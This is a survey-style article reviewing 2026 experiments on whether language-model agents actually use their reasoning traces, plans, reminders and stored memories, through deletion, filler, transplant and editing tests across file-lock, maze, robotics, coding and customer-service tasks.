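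An agent that doesn't reason before acting benefits much more from its earlier reasoning than one that does. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and made the agent choose a command immediately, with different amounts of its earlier text in the context. Qwen3-8B made 21 violations when the context kept only its old commands and 5 when it kept everything. Qwen3.5-9B made 39 and 5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the short explanations in the agent's visible replies, and adding the long reasoning behind them changed little.

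Qwen3.5-9B improved partly because it became more cautious. With everything kept, it made only 24 correct moves of log files, compared with 40 when it had only the commands and 67 when it had only the commands but reasoned first. Part of the improvement may also be a presence effect, since this model's violations fell from 39 to 26 when the researchers replaced each old reply with the word "Noted." repeated to the same length. Keeping only the sentences that gave a file's lock state brought violations down to 24, while keeping only sentences with words such as "move", "check" or "next" brought them down to 13. A record of what to do about the locks seems to have helped the agent most, although the researchers sorted the sentences by keyword, which is a crude method. Qwen3-8B got no benefit from "Noted." and showed a less clear difference between the kinds of sentence.

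Keeping earlier reasoning also mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven flips, Qwen3-8B violated the rule in 4.6% of attempts (25 violations) when it reasoned afresh each time and in 1.7% (9 violations) when it also kept its old reasoning. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 5.1 points. Keeping only the short replies did not help. Keeping the reasoning may simply have left the agent with less to redo. Even in the eight-turn episodes, it wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn with its old reasoning in view and about 8,300 without it.

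In another variant, the researchers wrote the whole exchange as plain text instead of using the models' usual chat format. Here, keeping the old reasoning in the history cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 17.7% to 7.6%. The old reasoning probably helped mainly as examples that prompted the model to write new reasoning, not as memory. When the history showed only commands, the model mostly copied that pattern, writing fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns, compared with 13% when the history included old reasoning.

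### Notes that have gone out of date

A retained note describes the situation at the time the agent wrote it. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points per model where the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked and where nothing had happened to the file since. They continued from each point twice, once with no new event and once with an announcement that the background job had just locked the file.

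When the note was still true, it helped Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning. The model moved the file in 36 of 75 cases with the note, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes. After the flip, when the latest message in the context had made the note false, the model still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with the note and in 10 without it. The note had almost the same effect when it was false as when it was true.

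Qwen3.5-9B did not show this rise. After the flip, it moved the newly locked file in 17 of 75 cases with its notes and 20 without them. The evidence that stale notes cause harm therefore comes from only one small model.

Both models responded much better to the announcement when they reasoned first. With notes in the context, and counting flips in both directions, an announcement shifted Qwen3-8B's moves in the right direction by 7 percentage points without reasoning and 33 points with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the shifts were 11 and 31 points. Reasoning had a similar effect when the researchers removed the notes, so its benefit was not specific to repairing them.

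Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One of the researchers read all 21 traces. In every one, the same file had flipped earlier in the episode, and the agent wrongly concluded that it was unlocked. In 11 of them, the agent wrote that the file had flipped "again". The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed, which made it harder to confuse two flips of the same file. The labels reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

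The starting figure is 26 here and 21 above because the 26 comes from a rerun of the original wording alongside the labels. Even with sampling off, the rerun gave the same command as before in only 96 to 117 of every 150 decisions made with reasoning.

### Filler, a correct table and another history's reasoning

The benefit of fresh reasoning could come from the extra computation that any text allows. To test this, the researchers took 400 saved points per model, supplied different text just before the command, and counted violations among the agent's attempts. The points all came from the third turn or later and sampling was off, so the rates can't be compared with those in the table above.

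| Text just before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

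The dots had no measurable effect, so for these models the content of the reasoning matters. More surprisingly, Qwen3-8B made 32 violations with the table of locks, compared with 21 with nothing, even though the table was what an ideal memory file would contain, accurate and placed right where the agent needed it. With the table, the model's lock checks fell from 155 to 18 and its moves nearly doubled, including some to files that the table listed as locked. This is the study's clearest evidence that remembering the state of the world and deciding what to do about it are separate problems, at least for a model that isn't reasoning.

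The researchers tested how strongly a model's action depends on its reasoning by swapping the reasoning between paired histories. The histories in each pair differed in one line, which made a log file locked in one version and unlocked in the other. The model first wrote reasoning for each version. The researchers then gave it the locked version with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, though it had never done so with the reasoning it wrote for the locked version. Given the unlocked version and the same reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs, so changing the history made almost no difference once the reasoning was fixed. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same swap.

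The models differed when the file's lock had changed once since the opening message, so that the agent had to work out the current state. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. Reasoning of either kind mostly stopped Qwen3.5-9B from moving the file. It did so in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own, compared with 98 without reasoning.

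Editing only the statements about the lock, as described earlier, hardly ever changed the action, and one trace shows why. The edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked, but a later line still read "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The agent appears to have acted on the plan at the end of the trace rather than on the fact the plan was based on.

Mouseli and Moayedi caution that their environment is tiny and that both models come from one developer. The swaps and stale notes test single decisions, and in most of the stale-note cases the researchers inserted the announcement themselves. The main limit is that the full history stayed in the context, so an agent that lost its old reasoning could always derive the same conclusion again. The experiment therefore shows that old reasoning is of little use to an agent that can easily redo it, but doesn't test whether it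 helps an agent that can't.

### Transplanted reasoning in a grid and a robot

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar transplant with a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The agent moves through a small text maze, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. On every turn it sees the whole maze and whether it holds the key, but nothing from earlier turns, so its reasoning can't serve as memory between turns.

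The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose a direction immediately. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. It gave 13% to 17% to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect. Early reasoning in this task mostly describes the maze, so the model may have taken its position from the transplanted description without checking it against the maze in the prompt.

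Okcu and colleagues found that a single sentence could also change the model's move. They added a line to a half-finished reasoning trace saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model had assigned less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested one. When it had assigned 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the suggestion.

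The result is different for robots, some of which are now controlled by programs that write reasoning before they act. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of one such program, DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm, and ran the same 100 episodes under each condition. The arm completed 86% of the tasks with the program's own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also completed 91% when the researchers reversed the stated action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". None of these differences from 86% is clearly more than chance, though with 100 episodes the study could have missed a real effect of up to about ten points.

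Editing the text affected the arm, whose gripper commands differed from those in the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited cases. But reversing the stated action changed the commands less often than gibberish did, and no edit measurably changed how closely the arm approached its target. In terms of the measures introduced earlier, $D$ is above zero and the directed effect is close to zero. The percentages probably overstate the text's direct effect, because once one command differs, the arm is in a different position for all later commands.

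Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a simulated car, and found stronger signs than in DeepThinkVLA that the reasoning guided the actions. When they used a second model to steer Alpamayo's reasoning towards correct descriptions of the road, its collision rate on 300 difficult clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The braking figures alone are more modest evidence. Alpamayo wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing after those statements nearly tripled, but the slowing per statement rose by only about a quarter.

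### Removing a scratchpad

Developers sometimes give an agent a "think" tool, a place to write private reasoning between its other actions. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, measured the effect of one such tool. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In their system, several agents describe possible patterns, and other agents then turn the descriptions into a program. They ran the underlying model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in reasoning switched off.

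Removing the think tool from the agents that write the program reduced the share of 400 puzzles solved within two tries from 57.5% to 51.75% (95% interval for the loss: 2.5 to 9 percentage points). The removal also cut the system's cost by about a third.

Like any deletion test, this one can't show whether the tool helped because of what the agents wrote in it or just because it was there. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that the benefit may have come from the extra text, from having a separate place for it, or from both. A version of the tool filled with dots would have helped to separate these explanations. The agents could also still explain themselves in other fields, so the loss from removing the tool doesn't measure the full value of reasoning in this system.

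### Deleting old reasoning from long tasks

The file-lock episodes last only eight or sixteen turns, so the whole history fits easily in the context. In real work, old reasoning accumulates, and the developer pays for the model to read it again at every step. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do without most of its old reasoning. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and was given 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and the web.

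After each step, their software split the agent's new reasoning into blocks at the blank lines. A second model read the blocks in context and scored each one by its average entropy:

$$H(B) = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log_2 p_t(v)$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of tokens in block $B$, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. A low score means that the second model's predictions had little uncertainty, so the block probably added little information. The software permanently replaced the lowest-scoring 80% of blocks with a marker and left all actions, tool calls and results in place. If the history was too long for the second model to process, the software skipped the deletion for that step, so later reasoning in a long task could remain in full.

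When reasoning was deleted, the average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read about a quarter fewer tokens. This doesn't show that deleting reasoning is harmless, because the whole gain came from the 60 security tasks, where the reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. The reward fell in coding, office work and web tasks, by an average of about 0.04 across those 200 tasks. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences.

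The security result is also hard to attribute to the choice of blocks. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, every kind of deletion tested raised the security score by at least 17 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting 5% of the reasoning tokens at random raised it by 20. The agent may have had a bad habit in security tasks that almost any deletion disrupted, or its unmodified run may have scored low by chance. The web results suggest that chance plays a part, since the same method raised the web score by 19.5 points on the smaller set but lowered it by 2.2 on the full set.

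A small change to the reasoning can also have large consequences later. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on this. Suppose the deletion never changes the next-action probabilities by more than $\epsilon$, as measured by $D$. Then over $K$ steps, the difference between the two sets of possible runs is at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^K$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 50 steps, that limit is already 0.64. The paper's figures are erratic, which fits this. Deleting 10% of the reasoning at random cut the total text the agent read by 61%, while deleting 20% cut it by only 44%.

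### Which old reasoning an agent needs

Wang and colleagues ran more informative tests, in which they stopped an agent partway through a task, changed what it could see, and let it continue. From one point in an office task, the agent scored 0.872 whether it kept all its reasoning or only the latest piece. Deleting only the latest piece lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 0.675. These scores suggest that the latest piece contained everything the agent still needed from its reasoning.

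The pattern is plausible, but these tests can't establish it. All four scores come from a single office state, and the paper does not give the number of runs. A companion test reports averages such as 5.33 requests per run, which would fit three runs each. That test also deleted all the reasoning, apparently from the same state, but the score was 0.815 instead of 0.675. That difference is larger than the drop from deleting the latest piece of reasoning.

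In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to a file. Clearing its reasoning then left the score unchanged at 0.759, but the agent wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning as before. Again, the paper doesn't give the number of runs. The result suggests that the file could replace the old reasoning without changing the final score, though the agent had to repeat some work.

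A third test removed an error message from the agent's history instead of its reasoning. When the message was visible, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine cases. When it was hidden, the agent reran a command in all nine and got the same error. These results are convincing for this one situation, but because the test removed a tool result, they show only that an agent will look up a missing fact if it can.

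To test whether the pattern holds more widely, Wang and colleagues examined 265 points from 31 tasks. At 52 of them, the agent had reached a conclusion or plan that existed only in its reasoning. It later reworked its reasoning or plan in 67% of those cases, compared with 36% of the 213 cases in which everything useful was already in code, files or tool results. Comparing points within the same task reduced the difference to about 20 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 37. The study was observational, and an agent may leave conclusions unwritten during the hardest parts of a task, when it is also most likely to change its mind.

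### Computation, memory or neither

Reasoning works mainly as computation when the agent already has the facts in view and has to work out an action from them. The sign is that removing old traces does little harm, while preventing the agent from writing a new one does a lot. The best-documented case is Qwen3-8B in the short file-lock episodes, where the dots and swap experiments confirm that its actions depend on what it wrote. The same may well be true of larger models, but these experiments don't test that, and a model that can solve the problem without writing anything down would need the trace less.

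For a trace to be needed as memory, it has to contain something that the agent can't recover from the rest of its context. Wang and colleagues put the opposite case in an equation. Let $Z$ be everything that stays in the context or in files, and $W$ the old reasoning. If

$$\pi(a \mid Z, W) = \pi(a \mid Z)$$

at every step, then deleting $W$ changes nothing. The secret word in Hangman breaks this condition completely, because it exists only in the trace. A conclusion that took the agent a long time to reach breaks it partially, since the agent could work it out again but may not, or may get it wrong. That would explain why old reasoning helped Qwen3-8B in sixteen turns and hardly at all in eight. It also means that one trace can change its role. A plan for a program is worth keeping until the agent has written the program, and much less afterwards.

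Some reasoning helps with neither the current action nor later ones. The robot arm did as well without its reasoning as with it. Even when an agent depends on its reasoning, part of the trace may come too late to affect its choice. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the maze agent's reasoning and made it choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace, and in nearly all the cases they could compare, this happened before the agent had written down its decision. Forcing an early answer is an imperfect measure, for the reasons Bogdan and colleagues gave. The added sentence could also often overturn a choice that looked settled, which shows that the agent was still reading. Without that sentence, though, about half of the trace typically left the choice unchanged.

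## Plans and to-do lists: following a plan and being guided by it

A plan is easier to check than a reasoning trace because it lists actions in advance, and an observer can compare them with what the agent does. But a match doesn't show that the plan guided the agent. For example, an agent that always runs the tests before submitting code will match a plan that includes this step, even if it never reads the plan.

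### Measuring compliance

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix real software bugs, most of them from SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on SWE-agent, software that lets a language model read, edit and run code, with one of four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch with tests (V). The plan comes from the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, so the study tests how agents treat a plan they are given rather than one they wrote.

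The researchers' software assigned each action to a phase and computed three scores. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $T$ the set of phases that occur in the run.

$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap T|}{|\Phi|} \qquad POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}}{|\Phi|} \qquad PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup T|}$$

Phase compliance ($PPC$) is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Order compliance ($POC$) uses the step at which each phase first occurs, and LIS is the length of the longest series of phases that began in the planned order. Phase fidelity ($PPF$) falls when the agent adds phases from outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. The overall score is the geometric mean:

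$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts writing a reproduction test at step 1, navigates the code only from step 5, patches it at step 8 and validates at step 10. In the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so $POC$ is 3/4. All four phases are present, and if no phase outside the plan appears, the overall score is $(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$. Another agent navigates, patches and stops. It scores 0.5 for both phases and order, since a missing phase can't be in the right place, and about 0.63 overall. The measure therefore penalises skipping phases much more than doing one early.

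### Compliance is not influence

Liu and colleagues also ran the agents without a plan. Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order in most runs, with some other actions in between. GPT-5 mini went through some of the phases, often skipping reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. The first two models had apparently learned something close to the standard workflow in training, so their compliance when given the plan is weak evidence that they were using it.

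By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 complied least of the four models when it had the plan, yet its success rate fell substantially when the researchers removed it. The success rates of Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fell only slightly. A plan can evidently affect an agent that doesn't follow it closely. R1's runs were also shorter without the plan, and the researchers suspect that it settled on a patch too early in those runs.

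A better figure for influence is the difference

$$\Delta PC = PC(\text{with plan}) - PC(\text{without plan})$$

where both terms score the agent's runs against the same plan. Suppose one agent scores 0.90 with the plan and 0.88 without it, and another scores 0.65 and 0.40. The first complies better, but the plan has moved it by only 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the second. The difference still misses effects that don't show up in the phases, such as more careful patches, so a researcher should compare success rates as well.

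The link between compliance and success is also hard to interpret. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. GPT-5 mini complied less on the bugs it fixed, though the difference was not statistically significant. It often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so bug difficulty affected both its compliance and its success.

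### When the agent would have done it anyway

$\Delta PC$ can understate a plan's influence. If an agent already scores 0.95 without the plan, the plan can raise its score by at most 0.05, even if the agent would obey any plan it received. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, measured how misleading this can be. Their agents had to look up two records, A and B, in either order. In each task, the researchers supplied a plan that put A first, a matching plan that put B first, or no plan.

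On 96 retail tasks, a model called gpt-5.6-luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. The effect of switching the plan splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{p_A(P_A) - p_A(P_B)}_{90.6} = \underbrace{p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing)}_{6.0} + \underbrace{p_A(\varnothing) - p_A(P_B)}_{84.6}$$

Here $p_A$ is the percentage of runs that chose A, $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two plans, and $\varnothing$ is no plan. Averaged over both directions, as in the directed effect defined earlier, the plan shifted the agent's choices by about 92 points. A researcher who only deleted the A-first plan would have found an effect of 6 points and might have concluded that the agent barely used the plan.

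The agent's default choice can depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a second experiment with 20 retail tasks, the same model without a plan chose A in 96.7% of runs when A was first in the account list, and never when the researchers reversed the list. Reversing the list therefore raised the effect of removing the A-first plan from 3 points to 100, while the effect of switching plans was 100 points with either list. A with-and-without comparison thus needs a second test in which the researcher edits the plan to recommend something the agent would not otherwise do.

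The instruction was easy for these agents to follow because neither order did any harm. A single sentence stating the priority worked almost as well as a full plan. Following the plan made little difference to the result. On 15 complete retail tasks, each run three times, the same model succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a plan and in 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans.

### Removing, adding and moving phases

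Liu and colleagues deleted individual phases from the standard plan. Without the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they had with no plan at all. Neither prompt asked for reproduction, so the three remaining phases must have drawn the agents away from their habit of reproducing bugs. Both also fixed noticeably fewer bugs. Deleting the validation phase hurt DeepSeek-V3 only slightly but hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because GPT-5 mini relies on validation to catch wrong patches.

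Adding phases to the plan didn't help. When the plan also included running the project's existing tests at the start and end, the two models that already ran them did slightly worse, and DeepSeek-V3's results fell further. The long test output seems to have distracted it from finding the bug. Adding a final phase for summarising the changes made almost no difference to three of the models.

The researchers also moved patching ahead of reproduction in the plan. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, which was close to what it did anyway, and fixed 196 of the 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified instead of 191. Devstral-small usually kept to its habit of reproducing the bug first, despite the plan, and fixed somewhat fewer.

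The paper concludes that a bad plan does more harm than no plan, but its evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is doubtful. When the reproduction phase was deleted from the plan, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 bugs, typing its commands as ordinary text until the software stopped the run. When a summary phase was added, it did so on 413. Asking for a summary at the end of the job should hardly affect how an agent finds a bug, so R1 was probably reacting to the changed wording of the prompt rather than to the quality of the plan.

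Chance also affects these comparisons. The researchers ran the standard plan three times, and the total number of runs implies that they ran each of the other seven settings once. Results differed between the three identical runs on 210 of the 497 bugs for DeepSeek-R1 and on 96 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers repeated their comparisons using only the bugs that had the same result all three times, and the pattern held. That check isn't quite fair to the edited plans, because an agent that fixes a bug 80% of the time has about an even chance of fixing it three times in a row, but would still fail one time in five on a fourth run with the same plan. A fourth run of the standard plan would have provided the rerun baseline.

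The standard plan also did some harm. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs that it failed to fix with one, though only 4 of these were among the bugs with stable results. In the cases the researchers read, an agent following the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

### Plans that agents write themselves

Very few experiments delete or edit a plan that the agent wrote itself. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, calls the effect of plans on outcomes "the most pressing open question". Some tests also change several things at once. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), turning planning off removes the agent's to-do list, the tool for updating it and three blocks of instructions about planning, so any difference in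 results could come from the instructions rather than the list.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that wrote a plan before starting with agents that didn't. The study tested three models on four benchmarks, covering household tasks in a text game, two kinds of web task and software bugs. Writing a plan raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, with changes between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points. On three of the benchmarks, agents carried out every step of their plan, in order, in only 12% to 45% of runs. Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In the text game, one model followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

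DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 48% of the household tasks when its plan was only in the context, and 84% when a program enforced the plan's structure by splitting the job into subgoals and handing each one to a worker agent. The program also changes which agent does the work and how, so the gain doesn't come only from keeping to the plan.

The closest thing to a deletion test is by Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, to write a plan early in each of 80 household tasks. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the request and plan removed, and compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally before it writes. Their measure is

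$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{plan}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{no plan}})$$

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second.

The plan's effect on the model's internal state therefore shrank quickly, but the agent may still have been using the plan. By the second action, both histories included the agent's first response, which it had written with the plan in view, so both carried some of the plan's influence. The histories also differed in length, and the researchers did not use filler text to control for that. In a small exploratory test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time.

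Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent loses its history. The agent completed 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only the system prompt and the last four messages, and 20.7% with those and the plan. Each figure covers 150 runs. The researchers give no margins of error because they no longer have the results by task. Still, the results give no sign that the plan could replace the rest of the history. An agent that plans to take a cup to the microwave still needs to know where it saw the cup.

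Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, damaged the contents of plans, among other inputs. In one financial task, they deleted a number from a plan carried over from earlier work, and the agent had to notice the gap and ask for the missing number. But their results combine such plans with other carried-over text, and the researchers, not the agent, supplied the plans. Research still lacks a test that edits an agent's own to-do list, for example by swapping two items or marking an unfinished one as done, and then tallies what the agent does next.

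### Judging adherence with a model

Self-written plans rarely fit a fixed list of phases, so researchers often have a language model judge whether the agent kept to them. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which uses several such judges. One reads the whole run and checks the actions against each step of the plan, including any revised plan. Another rates whether the plan was a good one. Others assess the choice and use of tools, logical consistency, efficiency and whether the agent met the goal. On 59 runs by research agents, the judges together found 95% of the 281 errors that human experts had marked, while a single general judge found at most 55%.

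This approach can handle a plan such as "find the 2019 report and compare its table with the new one", which Liu and colleagues' formula can't, but its scores are less repeatable. When the judges repeated their scoring, their agreement with themselves averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For plan quality, it was 0.63 until the researchers tuned the prompt. People also find it hard to judge whether agents have kept to their plans. Two annotators in Oota and colleagues' study agreed only modestly, with a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

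A judge that sees one run has the same limitation as the formula, because the run doesn't show what the agent would have done without the plan. Researchers could measure the plan's influence by also giving the judge runs with the plan removed, without telling it which runs those were. A low adherence score can also mislead. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where agents build browser games over about a thousand model calls, one model's adherence to its first plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of large tasks. Nearly all of the off-plan work still served the goal, and it was typically approved after the agent wrote the plan.

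### Reminders

An agent may neglect a plan that is in its context. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the standard plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, although only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably better. The reminders contained nothing new, so the improvement didn't come from added information. The researchers didn't test reminders with filler text, so the interruption itself may have helped.

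Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this kind of neglect "behavioral state decay". A requirement, failed command or diagnosis that the agent saw earlier no longer affects its decisions, even if it is still in the context. They added a second agent to manage memory. At each step, this memory agent reads the task and the last eight messages and updates a bank of facts and past attempts. It then either writes a short reminder for the acting agent's next decision or writes nothing.

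In one conversation, a simulated airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. The acting agent paid compensation based on the claim when it worked alone, but not when the memory agent reminded it to rely on verified records.

The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the acting agent and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, was the memory agent.

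| What the acting agent received | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | Solved, of 278 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 153 |
| Reminders when judged useful | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 170 |
| The whole memory bank at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 163 |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 171 |
| Reminders written without a bank | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 169 |
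| Search results from Mem0, a general memory product | 68.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 169 |

Wu and colleagues argue that choosing when to stay silent matters, because their full system has the best average when the three domains are weighted equally. But its lead over constant reminders comes from three airline conversations, and across all 278 conversations, constant reminders succeeded in one more. The results in the table are too close to rank the four best versions. Even the full system's 6-point gain has a margin of error of about 8 points in an unpaired comparison.

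The version without a bank kept no lasting record, yet it solved almost as many conversations as the full system, so some of the benefit probably came from a stronger model monitoring the weaker one. When Opus 4.6 was used for both roles, the gain was smaller, from 66.2% to 68.7% on τ²-Bench and from 37 to 39 of 85 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs.

Reminders do show that having text in the context isn't enough for an agent to use it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found a related result for agents that imagine the outcome of an action before taking it. Much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew when it had to choose, and notes recalling the history could provide part of that benefit with less compute.

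Restating a fact doesn't always work, as the correct table of locks in the file-lock experiments showed. The memory agent's reminders go further by picking out one fact and often stating what follows from it, for example that the airline's rules forbid changing this ticket. In those cases, the memory agent has already done part of the reasoning. To find out how much of the benefit comes from bringing neglected text back into view, researchers could insert the original sentence word for word at the same moments and compare the results with those from the rewritten reminder.

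## Stored experience: full histories and distilled lessons

A plan or reminder usually serves one task. A memory store can also carry experience from finished tasks into new ones, either as full histories of earlier attempts or as lessons distilled from them. Lessons are shorter and quicker for people to read, and a general rule might help with a task that no stored history resembles. But Zhao and colleagues, who edited agents' memories in the earlier examples, found that agents depended heavily on histories and much less on the content of lessons.

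### Four memory systems

The study tested four systems. ExpeL practises on training tasks, keeps its successful attempts, and draws lessons from both successes and failures. For each new task, it puts the lessons in the context along with the most similar successful attempts, up to six for questions about Wikipedia and two for household or shopping tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet revises a compact collection of heuristics, solution templates and code fragments after every task. For each new problem, it also retrieves the three most similar earlier ones with their answers. G-Memory, which serves a team of agents, stores lessons and two kinds of history: curated examples and logs of the team's earlier work.

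ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so the researchers could use it to check whether agents neglect lessons only because they have a full history to use instead. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and one to five sentences of advice, and the agent receives the three most relevant lessons.

The researchers used 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven sizes of Qwen3. The nine environments cover question answering, mathematics, online shopping, other web tasks and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Each memory system ran in only some of these environments, and ReasoningBank ran only in WebArena, a set of simulated websites.

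### Three edits to histories and four to lessons

In the paper's example, the agent has to find out why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich died. Its memory holds a history of a similar question, about whether Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker died first. In that history, the agent searched for each man, answered "Fleetwood Sheppard" and learned that this was correct. The memory also holds two lessons. One is to look up an exact name or title when search results conflict, and the other is to add details such as a person's role when a search keeps failing.

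| Record | Edit | What the agent sees instead |
|---|---|---|
| History | Empty | The heading "Here are some examples:" with nothing under it |
| History | Shuffle | The final answer first, then the two searches in their original order |
| History | Irrelevant | A question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, with searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes" |
| Lessons | Empty | The heading alone |
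| Lessons | Corrupt | Both lessons, with error markers in place of some words |
| Lessons | Irrelevant | Two general statements about literature and art |
| Lessons | Filler | Two short lines of dots and symbols |

These examples suggest that the edits to histories were harsher than the edits to lessons. The paper's appendix describes corruption as reversing causes, altering conditions or replacing verbs, but the printed example does none of these. It only drops five of the lessons' 54 words, so the advice is still readable. The irrelevant history is both off topic and nonsensical, because "yes" can't answer a question about a birthplace.

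### What happened when the records changed

When ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet ran on GPT-4o, removing the histories substantially lowered success on most tasks. Emptying the histories or replacing them with irrelevant ones had a similar effect. Corrupting, replacing or deleting the lessons usually made little difference.

The contrast is clearest in ALFWorld, where G-Memory ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than those in the file-lock experiments. The agents completed 105 of 134 tasks with their memory intact, 104 when filler replaced the lessons, and 64 when irrelevant histories replaced the curated examples. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the histories of the agent team's own earlier work reduced the number of completed tasks from 101 to 63.

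Chance can't plausibly explain losses of around 40 tasks, but a smaller loss is less certain. The Qwen agents solved nine fewer tasks when the histories of the team's own work were emptied. That is a drop of 6.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the runs are treated as independent. Some of the large losses may also have come from bad histories misleading the agents. Curated examples show an agent how to phrase the game's commands as well as how to solve a task, so an agent may need them partly to learn the phrasing.

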